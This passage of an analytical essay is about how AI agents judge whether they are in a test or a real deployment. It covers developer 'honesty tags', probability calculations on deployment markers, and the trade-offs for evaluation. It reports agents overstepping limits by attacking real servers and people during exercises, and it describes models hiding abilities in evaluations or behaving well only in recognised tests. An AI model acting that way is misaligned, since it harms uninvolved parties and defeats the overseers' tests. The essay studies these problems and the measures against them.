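The record of a successful check can also be copied into a test. An agent's state consists of the model's weights and a record of what has happened so far, and a host can copy both. When Anthropic investigated its incidents, it restarted models from saved records of real runs. Suppose a deployed agent correctly verifies the date and its connection to a live server, and researchers later start 99 test copies from its record. All 100 agents then have a record of the same genuine check, but only the original performed it.

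Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that ties an agent's identity to an isolated environment and keeps attestation records on a public ledger. This can prevent a copy on other hardware from using the original's identity, but the owner can still use the original environment for a test.

Companies also have good reason to use identical code in tests and deployments, so that the test results apply to the product their customers receive. The same model on the same server might answer a tester at 10:00 and a customer at 10:01. A complete and accurate report of the machine's software would look the same both times, because the difference is in who sent the question and what they do with the answer.

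The line between a test and a deployment isn't sharp either. Anthropic and AISI were both testing Mythos 5 when it attacked real systems and people. An agent in those tests could have correctly concluded that it was being tested and still been wrong to assume nobody would get hurt.

### Statements from the developer

No measurement of a machine shows what people intend to do with it, so developers could tell the model directly. But the model has little reason to believe them, because developers regularly place models in invented situations and anyone who writes to a model can claim that a situation is real.

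Finnveden was mainly concerned with offers to compensate an AI system for evidence that its goals differ from the company's, for instance by letting it use computing power for its own purposes. The system might reasonably suspect that the offer was another experiment and that it would get nothing in return.

His remedy is an "honesty string", a piece of text that a company reserves for honest communication. The company promises never to deceive a model when the string is present or mislead it about what the string is. It filters the string out of other people's messages so that a customer can't paste it in front of a lie. Users who want to prove their honesty could use the string if they let the company audit their requests.

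The string is not a cryptographic signature. Anyone who knows it and gets past the filter can use it. The root of trust is the company, including its filter and the employees who could get around it.

Finnveden also proposes that companies stop making fake offers to models and compensate models for any harm that results from helping people, especially if someone deceived them. Companies would have to save the models and their prompts so that people could later work out what the companies owe. The promise of compensation could make an offer worth accepting even if the model isn't sure every detail is true, but only if the model believes the promise.

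Forethought, a research organisation, turned these ideas into a sample policy for an imaginary company called MAGMA. A pair of "honesty tags" surrounds each statement that the company vouches for, and only designated administrators may use them. The company would also:

- train the model to tell the real tags from close imitations
- filter the tags out of messages from users and most internal tools
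- log every use and have a compliance officer review the logs each quarter
- report publicly on whether it kept to the policy, and protect employees who reveal violations

There are two exceptions. The tags may appear beside false statements in pretraining data, because people will discuss the policy online and some of what they write will be wrong. The company may also use false tagged statements to attack a model that must withstand any possible input, but only after training that model not to trust the tags.

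Forethought wants the policy to be public but leaves open whether to publish the tags. Publishing the tags would give a future model more evidence that they are genuine, but would also make it easier for users to try to get them past the filter.

A model would learn about all this mainly from data its developer selects. Finnveden and Forethought both hope that an advanced model could recognise a large body of real public discussion as too difficult or unlikely for a company to fake. That seems plausible for a promise that people argue about for years, but much less so for one that appears only in a prompt. Public discussion also takes time to build up, so a policy announced after a model's training cutoff can't help that model in this way.

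Developers already use training to communicate their intentions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its models to behave and is central to their training. An operator can't remove that influence just by editing the next prompt. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document, so developers can't assume that a model will understand or follow a policy just because it was included in training.

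### What happens without the marker

A company might be tempted to add an honesty marker to every real deployment, with a statement that the situation is real. Suppose a model starts with a 50% probability that it is in a deployment. All real deployments carry the marker, and so do 1% of tests because of mistakes or deliberate misuse. If the marker is present, then

P(real | marker) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%

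This is useful evidence, but it also makes the absence of the marker decisive:

P(real | no marker) = (0.5 × 0) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0

The model would recognise 99% of tests immediately. If an operator forgot the marker in a real deployment, the model would be certain that its actions had no consequences.

Allowing for such mistakes changes little. If 1% of real deployments lack the marker, a model without it should still think that it is 99% likely to be in a test. Rare use avoids this problem:

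| Real deployments with the marker | Tests with the marker | Probability that it is real with the marker | Probability that it is real without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% | Just under 50% |

The marker's strength as evidence of deployment depends on how much more common it is in deployments than in tests. How strongly its absence suggests a test depends mostly on what share of deployments use it. A company can therefore make an occasional statement very believable without implying that everything unmarked is a test. Forethought accordingly wants the tags to be rare and says that their absence should not normally count as significant evidence of deception.

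The third row is stricter than it looks because it allows only one misuse in every 100,000 tests. If misuse were as common as genuine use, at 0.1% of each group, the marker would not help tell the two groups apart.

### The cost to testing

The main argument for telling an agent more about its situation is that false beliefs can lead to real harm. Anthropic wrote in July, when it disclosed the first incidents, that whether an action is aligned or harmful depends partly on a model's understanding of its situation. An agent told that its connection is live has less reason to assume that strangers' servers are part of an exercise.

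Reliable statements would also allow promises that benefit both sides. Finnveden hopes an AI system with its own goals might help with safety research, or stop hiding its abilities in an evaluation, if it could trust people to keep their word. He praises an experiment in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered Claude a deal to reveal its misalignment and researchers kept the main promises. He advises against repeating an experiment from the "sleeper agents" paper that resembled such a deal, because nobody followed through when the model confessed.

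But the same knowledge can make tests less useful. A developer might test whether a model would seize power over people by giving it what looks like a chance to do so. If the model knows that the chance is fake, its restraint is poor evidence of how it would behave with a real one. A model that wanted to deceive its developer could behave well in every test it recognised and wait until deployment to misbehave.

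Developers also run experiments in which a model doesn't know that it is an AI, or believes that a different company trained it. Forethought considers such experiments valuable and points out that a model that always remembered its developer's honesty policy couldn't take part in them. Constant reminders of the policy might also distract the model from customers' questions. But if a company freely lies about its promises in experiments, its models have less reason to believe its genuine promises.

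As a compromise, Finnveden proposes ruling out deception only in a limited set of situations, such as offers of payment, and leaving most testing unchanged. A company could even tell its models that some of what they see about safety measures or dangerous subjects is false, without saying which parts. He thinks the resulting uncertainty would provide most of the benefits of deception. If a particular model has to withstand every kind of false input, including fake offers, the company would have to give up making credible offers to that model.

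This compromise seems better than either extreme, although its boundary is vague. Finnveden tried to write a more precise rule, but it also covered many ordinary cases of mutually beneficial trade. The compromise also does little to help an agent that is about to attack the wrong server, since nobody is offering that agent a deal.

A clear account of its permissions may be more useful to such an agent than a statement about whether the world is real. Anthropic thought its models probably would not have accessed the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. The same list of permitted systems can appear in a test and a deployment, so it doesn't reveal which one the agent is in.

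### Acting as if the consequences were real

An agent can also choose an action that would be acceptable whether or not its surroundings are real. This is often easier than finding out which is true, because the agent only has to consider what would happen if they were real.

When researchers asked a copy of Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, the answer was 5%. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 point and attacking an uninvolved company does 1,000 points of harm. The expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 points, so the attack is a bad choice even if the model's estimate is right. At 5%, going ahead makes sense only if the harm is less than 20 times the benefit.

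Anthropic reached a similar judgement about the malicious software package without any such calculation. It wrote in July that the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

An agent can act as if the consequences were real and still take part in legitimate tests. An overly cautious agent that refused to attack any computer would prevent a developer from measuring how well it can break into them. Professional security testers attack real systems with the owner's permission and within agreed limits. An agent can do the same in an exercise and stop when the only remaining route leads outside those limits.

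If a model reliably followed this rule, tests would also be more informative, because its behaviour would no longer depend on whether it recognised them. But training a model to do this may be difficult, and a developer who sees good behaviour in a test still has to determine whether the model is following the rule or has recognised the test.

The rule also doesn't help an agent that is wrong about its permissions. Opus 4.7 already believed the company it attacked was real, but assumed somebody had arranged the attack. An agent therefore has to ask who authorised an action as well as whom it could harm.

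An agent also shouldn't believe every claim it reads. Someone might falsely tell it that thousands of people will die unless it shuts down a power station. If the agent were certain this was true, it could do serious harm out of caution. It should take the possible effects of its actions seriously but still be willing to doubt the reasons people give for them.

For the agent of 4 December, this might mean making a backup, checking that it can restore the data, and asking a responsible person before it deletes a table. These steps take a few minutes and could save the company's records if the agent is in a real deployment rather than a test.
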